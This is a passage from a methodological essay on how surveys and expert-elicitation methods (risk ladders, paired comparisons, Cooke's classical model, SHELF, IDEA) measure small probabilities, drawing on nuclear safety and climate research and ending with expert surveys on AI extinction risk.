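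The "1 in x" format did worse than the other three scales at reproducing people's rankings, getting the same answer twice and avoiding missing or incorrect answers. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1-in-X survey on extinction, even though its format also lets people express tiny probabilities.

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, went further by checking answers against behaviour. They asked people for their chance of catching H1N1 (swine) flu, and of dying from it if they did. They then gave anyone who answered between 0% and 1% a follow-up question with more options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and self-reported behaviour. So at least some of the distinctions people made below 1% reflected real differences in what they thought.

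Fine distinctions also contain information at higher probabilities. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that superforecasters' predictions became significantly less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest ten percentage points. This suggests that superforecasters can reliably distinguish at least a dozen levels of probability. However, the forecasts were about geopolitical events, and the researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is barely affected by differences below 1%.

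Answers to a question about risk can predict people's behaviour without showing that their probability estimates are accurate. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* cites a study of flu vaccination in which a question answered in words predicted behaviour better than one answered in percentages. An answer such as "quite small" can distinguish worried people from unworried ones without specifying a numerical probability.

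To test whether people's probabilities are at the right level, researchers need to know the true risk. Carman and Kooreman (2010), in *Flu Shots, Mammogram, and the Perception of Probabilities*, compared a Dutch panel's answers with epidemiological models. They randomly assigned people to an open-ended question, a line, or a line that magnified the area around the cursor. Across the three formats combined, the median answer for a woman's chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years without mammograms was 20%, while the model's median was 0.21%. Visual scales alone do not give people a sense of how large a risk is.

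Carman and Kooreman also asked for the chance of dying with preventive care, so their data show how well people judge one risk relative to another:

| | Typical perceived reduction in the risk of death | Reduction according to medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, breast cancer over ten years | 43% | 15% |
| Flu shot, influenza over one year | 1.4% | 80% |

For mammograms, the relative judgment was far better than the absolute one. People thought that screening leaves 57% of the risk, when the right figure was 85%, so their relative judgment was off by a factor of 1.5, while their absolute judgment was off by a factor of a hundred. This accuracy did not extend to the flu shot. People thought that it leaves almost 99% of the risk, when the right figure was 20%, an error by a factor of five. Some even put the risk of death higher with the shot than without it. Carman and Kooreman mention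 that many people distrust vaccines, and that the press had covered several sudden deaths after flu shots in Israel. Comparing two answers removes an error that affects both equally, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about how the two risks differ.

### Risk ladders

A risk ladder is a chart that lists hazards from least to most probable. Public agencies have used these charts to help householders interpret unfamiliar numbers, such as a measurement of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes. Householders find their measurement on the ladder and see which familiar risks lie above and below it.

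In 1994 Sandman, Weinstein and Miller tested whether people respond to the risk itself or to its place on the chart. They gave people hypothetical readings for radon or asbestos and varied where the reading appeared on the chart. People saw a greater threat when the reading was higher up.

The designer of a risk ladder has a lot of freedom over how high a risk appears on it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment in which people saw a 12% or a 0.1% risk of dying from the disease, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale from 0% to 100%, a 0.1% risk is practically at the bottom. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100%, it would be two-fifths of the way up, and a 12% risk about four-fifths.

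These experiments gave people a number and asked how large it seemed. Experts in an AI survey instead start with an impression of how likely a catastrophe is and have to find a number for it. If position on the ladder affects them too, it could change their answers a lot. Suppose an expert feels that extinction through AI belongs about a third of the way up any ladder they are shown. On a logarithmic ladder from one in a million to 1 in 10, that is about 1 in 21,500. On one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it is about 1 in 126. The same impression would produce a probability about 170 times as large on the second ladder.

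### Scale information or anchoring

On one interpretation, answers change when people see reference events because the events give them a sense of scale they lacked. Someone who answers 1% for an event they consider almost impossible may not realise that this is more than twice the chance of rolling three sixes with three dice. Once they see that comparison, they can give a number closer to what they believe. On this view the new answer is better, because the old one partly reflected a misunderstanding of percentages.

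The other interpretation is anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward a number they were shown beforehand. People who see a list of one-in-a-million hazards may give a tiny probability because they have just seen tiny numbers. They would have given a larger one after a list of common hazards, and neither answer would be strong evidence of their beliefs.

Both accounts predict that very rare reference events will lower the answers of someone who starts at 1%. So if a survey adds only rare events and the answers fall, the result doesn't show which account is right.

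A better experiment would use questions with known answers and two sets of reference events, both accurate. The target could be the chance that someone known only to live in England dies on the road within a year, which O'Hagan and colleagues put at about 1 in 20,000. One randomly chosen group would see throws of two, three and four sixes, with chances from 1 in 36 to 1 in 1,296. Another would see yearly risks of death in the United States that Mellers and colleagues list: terrorism (1 in 3.5 million), floods (1 in 8 million) and earthquakes (1 in 9 million). A third group would see no reference events. In their purest forms, the two accounts predict something like this:

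| | No reference events | Dice throws | Rare causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference events give a sense of scale | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reference events only anchor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3 million |

If the reference events give people a sense of scale, both groups' answers should move toward the true probabilities, and so toward each other. If the events act as anchors, each group's answers should move toward the probabilities in its own set, and the rare causes of death should push answers past the truth. The experiment would need several target events, including some that are more common than most people think, because a method that only lowers answers will look accurate whenever the true probability is low.

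Real results would probably mix anchoring and learning. Researchers could measure anchoring by the gap between the two groups given different reference events, and learning by how much those groups improve on the group given none. In the causes-of-death study, one starting figure was fifty times the other and typical estimates differed about twofold, so anchoring occurred but was much weaker than in the table. That study had no group without a starting figure, so it can't show whether the figures helped.

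People might also treat the reference events as a hint. In *Open-Ended vs. Closed-Ended Questions to Measure Knowledge of Likelihood of Benefits and Harms*, half of the respondents wrote down how many people in 100 get colon cancer, and the other half chose from 2, 6, 14, 24 and 43. A respondent with no idea could reasonably suppose that the researchers had put the right answer somewhere in the middle. To distinguish this effect from anchoring, an experimenter could tell some participants that a computer had picked the numbers at random. Those participants should no longer treat the numbers as a hint, but the numbers might still anchor their answers.

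Reminding people of similar events can change their estimates, even when the reminder gives no probabilities. In *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. When the question mentioned only one game between the Chicago Bulls and the Detroit Pistons, fans gave the Bulls a 72% chance on average. When it also gave the dates of two other games between the same teams, the average fell to 63%. Answers about two further pairings also moved closer to 50%. The researchers think that a series of similar events draws attention to luck, while a single event draws attention to what one knows about it. For a rare event, moving toward 50% would raise the estimate. Mentioning dice in a question about AI might have that effect, but an experiment on basketball games can't show whether it does.

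An AI survey could still run half of the experiment by showing some experts reference events with high probabilities and others reference events with low ones. If the two groups' estimates of extinction through AI differed tenfold, the choice of reference events alone could change the result by that much. If the groups agreed, anchoring would be a weaker objection, but there would still be no outcome to check their shared answer against.

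### Describing an event in more detail

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability that A happens rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)],

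where s is the support for each description. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has 98. The judged probability is then 2%.

According to the theory, unpacking a description by listing some of the ways the event could happen also tends to increase its support. If an interviewer asks about "an AI catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids or a loss of human control", the expert thinks of possibilities that "an AI catastrophe" alone did not bring to mind. If support rises from 2 to 4, the judged probability rises to 3.9%, although both phrases describe the same event. Judging the parts separately can increase the total further.

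The unpacking effect also appears when people have a financial reason to avoid it. In experiments summarised by The Journalist's Resource, Ulrich Sonnemann and colleagues had participants trade contracts whose prices work like probabilities. Contracts on the temperature in Münster, Germany, closed at an average of 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and 0.496 for anything higher, which adds up to 0.85. A single contract covering 20 degrees or more traded at only 0.707. The gap between the parts and the whole averaged 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. Caltech reported that the researchers found similar results outside the laboratory, including in 153 prediction markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs.

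Asking for comparisons does not automatically prevent this. If "nuclear war" also has a support of 2, an expert who hears the short description of AI catastrophe should judge the two equally probable. After the longer description, AI catastrophe has twice the support of nuclear war. Describing one hazard in a paragraph and the other in two words may therefore change an expert's ratio, or even ranking, of the two as easily as a percentage. Descriptions of similar length and detail would reduce the problem.

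### The pull toward equal shares

When people know little about a set of possibilities, they tend to give each the same chance, and the wording of a question can change how many possibilities they consider. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, each with an equal share of 1/2. They asked others how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, each with an equal share of 1/7. People gave higher probabilities with the first wording, although both describe the same event. This effect is called partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

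The original experiments were small, with between 42 and 144 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. The medians were:

| Event | Equal share (yes-or-no wording / list wording) | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, list wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of next week | 50% / 14% | 24% | 15% |
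| Michigan wins a scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 50% / 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM gains more than the 29 other stocks in an index | 50% / 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% / 71% | 60% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 job offers among 100 applicants | 50% / 10% | 70% | 50% |

On the weekday question, the list wording has the larger equal share and produced the higher answers, so list wordings do not simply lower every estimate. Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments. The difference on IBM, the rarest event, was too unreliable to count as a replication. Among people who got the IBM question first, the averages were 22% and 14%, but only one of two statistical tests met the stricter threshold that Ding and Feldman had set for such checks.

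They also asked everyone for the probability that each event would *not* happen. The two answers generally added up to 100%, as support theory predicts for an event and its opposite. The exception was again IBM under the list wording, where the two averages added up to about 94%. So people can pass this test of coherence and still change their answers when the question is worded differently.

One experiment asked people to choose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a particular stock gained the most, instead of asking for a probability. In the original version, which used General Motors, 23% took the bet under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the list wording. In the replication, which used IBM, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. The wording could still have changed people's estimates without changing their choices. Anyone maximizing expected payment should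 refuse the bet at any probability below 20%, so a person whose estimate moved from 5% to 10% would keep the $10 either way. The replication also did not pay out on people's choices.

### A rare event as one of two options and one of five

Surveys often print the list of possibilities instead of merely hinting at it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that the probabilities people assign are biased toward an equal share for each listed event. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu describe such judgments as a mixture of the support for an event and an equal share. This is the same kind of mix as in Enke and Graeber's model, with the equal share as the default. With n options and a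 weight of w on the equal share,

reported probability = (1 − w) × probability based on evidence + w/n.

Ding and Feldman's averages give a rough idea of w. If everyone adopted the division that the wording suggested, the weight was about 4% for IBM, 8% for lacrosse, 15% for Sunday, 31% for the job offer and 47% for the weekday question. A weight of 10% is therefore not extreme. It produces these answers:

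| Probability based on evidence | Reported as one of two options | Reported as one of five options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 11% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

For probabilities of 0.1% or less, the answer depends almost entirely on the number of options. An expert who believes the probability is 0.01% reports 5% on a yes-or-no question and 2% on a list of five, both hundreds of times too high. Adding options lowers the answer only because an equal share for each option is then smaller.

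The drift is much weaker if people mix log-odds instead of percentages. With the same weight of 10%, a probability of 0.1% becomes 0.20% with two options and 0.17% with five. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a third account, in which people imagine a number of cases, count how often the event occurs, and combine the count with a prior assumption that all options are equally likely. If this assumption adds one case per option, someone who imagines 18 cases without a catastrophe reports 1 in 20, or 5%, with two options and 1 in 23, or 4.3%, with five. Someone who imagines 198 such cases reports about 0.5% in both formats. This fits the finding that partition dependence is stronger when people know less. It also suggests that expertise should help if experts have more relevant cases to draw on, which is doubtful for AI catastrophe.

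The drift toward equal shares can also raise the total probability of catastrophe that an expert reports. One Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer in several rounds) used five levels of severity for harm from AI. A simpler list might have five options, made up of four kinds of AI catastrophe and "no catastrophe". An expert whose evidence supports 0.1% for each kind, but who gives 10% weight to equal shares, would report 2.1% for each and 8.4% for all four together. Asked a yes-or-no question about any AI catastrophe, the same expert would report 5.4%. The five answers on the list still add up to 100%, so they would pass the usual coherence check. Detecting the problem would require giving a different list to a second group of experts.

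Lists also distort the ratios between probabilities. If the evidence supports probabilities of 0.1% for one catastrophe and 0.01% for another, the reported figures on a list of five are 2.09% and 2.01%. The order is right, but the ratio has shrunk from 10 to 1.04. Researchers therefore can't reliably use such a list to calculate how many times more probable one catastrophe is than another. Asking for the ratio directly avoids this particular distortion, though experts who know little about either event might default to calling them equally probable.

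## Expert elicitation in nuclear safety and other hazard fields

Safety assessments of nuclear plants need figures for how often operators make mistakes, such as reading the wrong meter. Few such figures existed when the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 drew attention to human error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore funded research on whether experts could supply them, and whether the experts should state probabilities or compare how likely different mistakes were.

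*Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) described five procedures, including direct estimation, paired comparison, and a chain of ratio judgments that are converted into probabilities using one known probability. Seaver and Stillwell thought people were much better at saying which of two errors is more likely than at estimating numbers, especially very small ones. Their evidence was the study of causes of death, in which people usually picked the more common cause but judged the ratios badly. They also noted that doctors and nurses, who are otherwise fairly well calibrated, tend to overestimate the probability of events with severe consequences. AI researchers might likewise overestimate the probability of a catastrophe.

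### Thirty-five operator errors, judged in two formats

Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, tested direct estimation and paired comparison on the same 19 experts, who were certified instructors for boiling water reactors with an average of 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. Instructors see many different operators respond to simulated accidents, so they had relevant memories to draw on.

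The instructors judged errors in 35 tasks, of which 15 involved whole plant systems and 20 involved single components such as instruments and controls. They first chose the likelier error in every pair within each group, 295 choices in all. Then they marked a probability for each error on a logarithmic scale that ran from certainty down to 1 in 10 million and was labeled both in decimals and as "1 chance in X".

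The instructors rarely contradicted themselves in the paired comparisons. The component tasks form 1,140 sets of three, and the average instructor gave circular answers in about 45 of them, compared with about 285 for someone choosing at random. Direct estimates can't be circular, so this result doesn't favour either format.

Comer and colleagues measured how similarly the instructors ranked the tasks, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Paired comparisons scored 0.54 for system tasks and 0.57 for component tasks, while direct estimates scored 0.39 and 0.42 respectively. Part of this advantage probably comes from the number of judgments. Each instructor's paired-comparison rank for a component task combined 19 choices, so one mistaken choice had little effect, but the direct rank depended on a single mark. The measure also doesn't reflect how far apart the instructors' probabilities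 were. For one system task, the direct estimates ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

As a group, the instructors gave similar results in both formats. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.94 for system tasks and 0.89 for component tasks. Individual instructors were less consistent. Those who ranked a task unusually high in one format tended to do so in the other, but the average correlation was 0.56 for system tasks and 0.36 for component tasks. Everyone made the paired comparisons first, so practice may have improved the direct estimates or brought them closer to the comparisons.

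The instructors considered their paired comparisons more accurate, rating them 2.1 on a scale from 1 (accurate) to 6 (inaccurate), compared with 3.1 for direct estimates. But they found the two formats about equally difficult, and comparisons took longer. In half an hour an expert could make about 100 comparisons, or give 35 direct estimates with upper and lower bounds. Comer and colleagues recommended at least 10 to 12 experts for paired comparisons and six for direct estimation. In the abstract of their report, they prefer direct estimation for its ease of use and the quality of its results, but in the conclusions they find only minor differences in quality and leave the choice to practical considerations.

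### Turning choices into error rates

Paired comparisons produced only a scale of relative likelihood, which the researchers calculated from the share of instructors choosing each error, using Thurstone's model. To convert the scale into probabilities, they drew a straight line through "anchor" tasks whose probabilities came from another source, as in the example with dice throws:

log₁₀ p = as + b

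Here p is the probability of the error and s is its scale value.

One source, a handbook of human error rates for nuclear plants, gave error probabilities of 1 in 10,000 for the component task with the lowest scale value (−1.417) and 1 in 4 for the one with the highest (1.024). The line through these two points, log₁₀ p = a × scale value + b, has a = 1.392 and b = −2.028. A task with a scale value of 0.074 therefore has log₁₀ p = 1.392 × 0.074 − 2.028 = −1.925, or a probability of 1.2%.

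The researchers could also use the instructors' own direct estimates for the two anchors, which were much lower, at about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 25. With the comparisons unchanged, the same task then has a probability of 0.08%, about fifteen times lower.

The next table shows how much the anchors affected the probabilities for four component tasks that were never used as anchors. The probabilities are calculated from the published scale values and constants.

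| Scale value | Asked directly | Two anchors, instructors' estimates | Two anchors, handbook | Four anchors, instructors' estimates | Four anchors, handbook | Four anchors, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 0.005% | 0.0014% | 0.052% | 0.0041% | 0.023% | 0.11% |
| −0.41 | 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.25% | 0.026% | 0.083% | 0.17% |
| 0.07 | 0.3% | 0.081% | 1.2% | 0.16% | 0.30% | 0.24% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 3.0% | 20% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.48% |

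With two anchors, switching from the instructors' estimates to the handbook's multiplies every probability in the table by between 6 and 36. The increase is largest for the rarest errors because the two sources disagreed most about the rarer anchor. Using four anchors brings the two sets of probabilities much closer together, which is why Comer and colleagues recommended using more than two.

Four anchors can still mislead if their probabilities are too similar. Simulator error rates were available for only four of the component tasks, and all were within a fairly narrow range. The line fitted to them is nearly flat, so it makes the most likely error in the table only about four times as probable as the least likely. When four of the instructors' direct estimates are used as anchors instead, the most likely error is about 1,100 times as probable as the least likely.

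The level was also the main source of statistical uncertainty. For the component tasks, the upper and lower 95% confidence limits differed by a factor of 3 to 43 for the direct estimates, and by a factor of 75 to 3,000 for the paired-comparison estimates with four handbook anchors. Most of the uncertainty in the paired-comparison estimates came from a and b, while the scale values were fairly stable.

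If all 19 instructors pick the same error, the model implies an infinite distance between the two errors, so the researchers replaced 100% with 97.5%, however large the real gap was. Comer and colleagues therefore advised comparing only similar tasks with roughly similar probabilities. Comparing AI catastrophe with hazards that every expert considers far more probable would reveal almost nothing about how much more probable those hazards are.

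### Did the experts get the error rates right?

Nobody had counted how often most of these errors happen, so Comer and colleagues could not check the estimates' accuracy directly. Instead, they compared the estimates with the handbook's figures. Direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with them. For paired comparisons, the report gives a correlation of 0.57 in one place and 0.40 in another. These correlations are weak evidence about accuracy, since Seaver and Stillwell describe the handbook's probabilities as mostly extrapolations from loosely related data or its authors' own judgment.

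In 1997 the human reliability specialist Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a better test of accuracy. They gave 30 British assessors 30 tasks with known error rates and divided the assessors equally among three methods, THERP, HEART and JHEDI. In all three, the assessor starts from standard error rates and derives an estimate for the task. About 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate, and 38% within a factor of three. Kirwan and colleagues concluded that the methods were reasonably accurate. The results show what trained people can achieve when they start from collected data, but they don't settle whether relative or absolute questions work better, because none of the methods used paired comparisons.

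French (2010), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, also concluded that no single method is likely to suit all purposes, and called for much more comparative research. *A Bayesian approach to comparing human reliability analysis methods* (2022) reported that the field still lacked a rigorous way to compare methods quantitatively, and the results of its own comparison changed with the data set.

Some analysts of rare accidents still prefer comparisons. In his training slides *Paired comparison methods*, van Dorp argues that people have no natural feel for probabilities around one in a million. He would consider direct questions only when an expert has seen the event many times, which is unusual in risk analysis. *A Bayesian paired comparison approach for relative accident probability assessment* (Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues, 2006) uses experts' comparisons to estimate how the probability of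 an accident changes with the conditions. Relative judgments suit this purpose because a manager choosing between two safety measures may only need to know which reduces the risk more.

### Anchors for an event without precedent

Nuclear plant operators can repeat the same task many times in a simulator while researchers count their errors. If operators get a step wrong once in 1,000 attempts on average, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten errors. Experts can use that measured rate as an anchor when they estimate the probability of similar errors. They have no such anchor for AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure how often AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

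Seaver and Stillwell considered two options for cases where no suitable error rate exists. The first was to use events of another kind, such as deaths from various causes. They warned that experts on nuclear plants may find these hard to judge, which would make the calibration questionable. They recommended the second option, which was to have the experts directly estimate the rates of a few errors and use those estimates as anchors, provided that the researchers choose errors the experts can estimate well.

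AI researchers know little about floods or asteroids, so their comparisons of AI events with these hazards may be poor even if the hazards' probabilities are well established. A survey could instead use the researchers' direct estimates for some AI events as anchors, but this would bring back the absolute judgments that the comparisons were meant to replace. It could still help if researchers can judge some AI events much better than others, because the survey could then ask for numbers only where they have good evidence.

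Less serious AI failures are one possible source of such evidence. Suppose an AI system breaks one rule in 10% of tests and a stricter rule in 1%, and paired comparisons give these failures scale values of 2 and 1. For a catastrophe with a scale value of −3, the line gives a probability of 1 in a million. If the second failure rate were really 1.6%, the result would be about 1 in 100,000, so an error of a factor of 1.6 in one anchor changes the result by a factor of ten.

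The error grows because the catastrophe lies far outside the range of the anchors. Comer and colleagues avoided this when they took two anchors from the handbook or from the instructors' own estimates. They chose the tasks with the lowest and highest scale values, so every other task lay between them. An AI catastrophe would probably be rarer than any failure researchers have counted, so no counted failure could serve as the lower anchor.

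The units also differ, and converting a failure rate per test into a probability per century requires knowing how many opportunities for failure there will be and how often a failure would lead to disaster. Nuclear engineers make a similar conversion, from the probability of an operator's mistake to that of a reactor accident, using a model of the plant that specifies which equipment must also fail. Experts disagree about which steps would lead to an AI catastrophe, as well as how probable each step is. Comparisons based on counted failures may therefore be more useful for individual steps, such as whether a monitoring system misses a dangerous action, than for the catastrophe as a whole.

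### Cooke's classical model

Researchers can also use known answers to find out which experts to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for this, which he called the classical model and described in a 1991 book. Experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed questions", whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. Each expert's results on the seed questions determine how much weight that expert gets.

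For each quantity, experts usually give three values. They think the true value has a 5% chance of lying below the first, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were right would do at least this badly by chance. With N seed questions, the usual approximation starts from

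D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as D. This is how two experts might do on ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
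| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| First expert | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The second expert's ranges were too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them. But an expert could easily score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when they concentrate their probability in a narrower range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration usually affects the weight far more, because calibration scores can differ several hundredfold between experts, as they do here, while information scores tend to differ much less.

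Cooke's weights naturally do well on the seed questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 professional studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated.

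The decision analyst Robert Clemen had raised doubts about the method in 2008. When he set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. The 2017 result is more favourable, but it uses the same two scores the method uses to choose its weights. A reader who cares mainly about calibration could reasonably prefer the simple average. Studies often have only about ten seed questions, so a few lucky answers can change an expert's weight considerably.

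### What seed questions about AI could validate

AI researchers could answer seed questions about the best score on a test in six months, the cost of running a model next year or the number of reported security incidents. Their answers would show whether their ranges for near-term developments are too narrow, and which researchers judge these developments well. Some seed questions could be comparisons, such as how many times as often one model will fail a safety test as another. The results would show whether the true ratio is usually about ten when an expert says "ten times", at least for events of that kind.

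Good results on the seed questions would not validate the same expert's probability of AI catastrophe. Those questions concern measurable quantities that change gradually, while a catastrophe is a single event that may depend on entirely different mechanisms. Seaver and Stillwell point out that even weather forecasters, who judge probabilities very well in their own work, don't carry this skill over to other subjects.

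Seed questions are also a weak test of how well experts judge small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives upper limits that should be exceeded only once in 1,000 questions, but the true values exceed them once in 100. The expert understates this risk tenfold, yet has a 90% chance of having no limits exceeded in ten seed questions, compared with 99% for a perfectly calibrated expert. Ten questions can reveal badly overconfident ranges, like those of the second expert in the table, but they can hardly distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

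### Fitting a distribution to experts' rankings

Cooke and colleagues also worked on rankings. With their technique, probabilistic inversion, analysts look for a distribution of scores that would reproduce how often experts rank one item above another. Dutch researchers used it in 2010 to help prioritise 86 pathogens that might spread from animals to people. Panel members ranked disease scenarios described by seven criteria, such as how easily a disease passes between people. The researchers then found criteria weights that reproduced these rankings and used them to score the pathogens. The scores measured each pathogen's priority, so they did not need to be probabilities.

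Suppose someone tried to get probabilities this way when 75% of experts consider hazard A more probable than hazard B. A computer draws many pairs of probabilities for the two hazards, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. Hazard A is more probable in half of these pairs. If the computer gives those pairs three times the weight of the others, they carry 75% of the total weight, matching the share of experts who consider A more probable.

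The weighted geometric mean is then about 1 in 1,200 for A and 1 in 8,300 for B. But if the initial range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the same answers produce about 1 in 68 and 1 in 147. The level of these estimates comes almost entirely from the range the analyst chose, and even the ratio between the hazards falls from about 7 to about 2. Probabilistic inversion can summarise how experts disagree about the ranking of hazards, but analysts need another source for the size of the risk.

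### Climate tipping points under different warming scenarios

Climate scientists have also estimated the probabilities of large events without close precedents in the modern record. In 2009 Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published an elicitation of 43 scientists on five possible tipping points: a major change in the Atlantic overturning circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift in the El Niño cycle. Each scientist gave probabilities for the tipping points they knew about.

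The scientists gave ranges instead of single probabilities for low, medium and high warming. Kriegler and colleagues used these ranges to calculate cautious lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. The bounds were 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C and 56% for warming above 4°C, both relative to 2000.

A range lets an expert express doubt about the probability itself. Someone who puts the chance of crossing a tipping point between 1% and 30% can say so, while a form that accepts only one number might record 10% and leave out the doubt. Asking about each warming scenario separately also removes one source of disagreement. Two scientists who agree about how ice responds to heat can still give very different overall probabilities for the loss of an ice sheet if they expect different amounts of warming.

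In this design, each scientist judges the same event under several conditions, which gives both absolute answers and a comparison. The lower bound for high warming is 3.5 times the lower bound for medium warming, but the ratio of the true probabilities could be different. If the true probability of a tipping point were 40% under medium warming, well above its bound, and 60% under high warming, the ratio would be only 1.5. A researcher who wants the ratio has to ask for it or calculate it from each expert's answers.

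An AI survey could similarly ask for the probability of catastrophe under different assumptions about how quickly AI advances or how strictly governments regulate it. Each expert's answers would show how much that expert thinks the condition matters, even if the overall level of the probabilities is unreliable. Warming is measured in degrees, so the scientists could be fairly sure they were judging the same scenarios, but "strict regulation" would need a much more detailed definition.

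### What current guidance recommends

Widely used elicitation guidance mostly relies on absolute questions. In 2014 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published detailed guidance on three approaches, Cooke's model, the Sheffield method and Delphi surveys. In all three, experts normally give numbers. Much of the guidance covers how to define the question precisely, choose suitable experts and train them before they answer.

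In the Sheffield method, which researchers usually run with materials called SHELF, experts write down their judgments privately before discussing them. A facilitator then helps the group agree on a probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. Experts typically start with the limits of what is plausible, so that an early best guess doesn't anchor their later judgments.

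Some of the steps that follow implicitly ask experts to compare probabilities. To find the median, an expert looks for a value that the true answer is equally likely to lie above or below. To find a quartile, the expert divides the range on one side of the median into two equally likely parts. This works well for a quantity such as next year's number of infections, but less well for AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, so there is no range of outcomes to divide.

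The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has a version for single events. Experts give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, and then their best estimate. They see each other's answers, discuss the reasons, and privately answer again. The researchers average the second set of answers. The discussion can reveal that two experts understood the question differently, a problem the researchers could not fix by any calculation on the final answers.

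None of these protocols makes paired comparison its standard format, and none was designed specifically for very small probabilities. EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty, for example, offers a scale of verbal categories with probability ranges, and the lowest category, "almost impossible", covers 0% to 1%. An expert who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1 in 200 would choose the same category as one who puts it at 1 in a million. A survey using this scale would need several more categories below 1%.

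## Surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities directly

The best-known direct estimates of AI risk come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results were still unpublished in March 2026, according to an update on the Manifold betting market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), so the latest published answers are from October 2023.

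Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, offered them $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part in the survey. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this cannot explain the results. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as the median for all respondents. A large bias is therefore unlikely, though researchers who ignored several reminders may differ from those who responded in ways nobody measured.

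The response rate matters less for testing whether wording affects answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different versions of many questions, so the groups who saw each version should differ only by chance. Even if the sample gave higher probabilities than the rest of the profession would, a difference in answers between versions is still evidence that wording affected them.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

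All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
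|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
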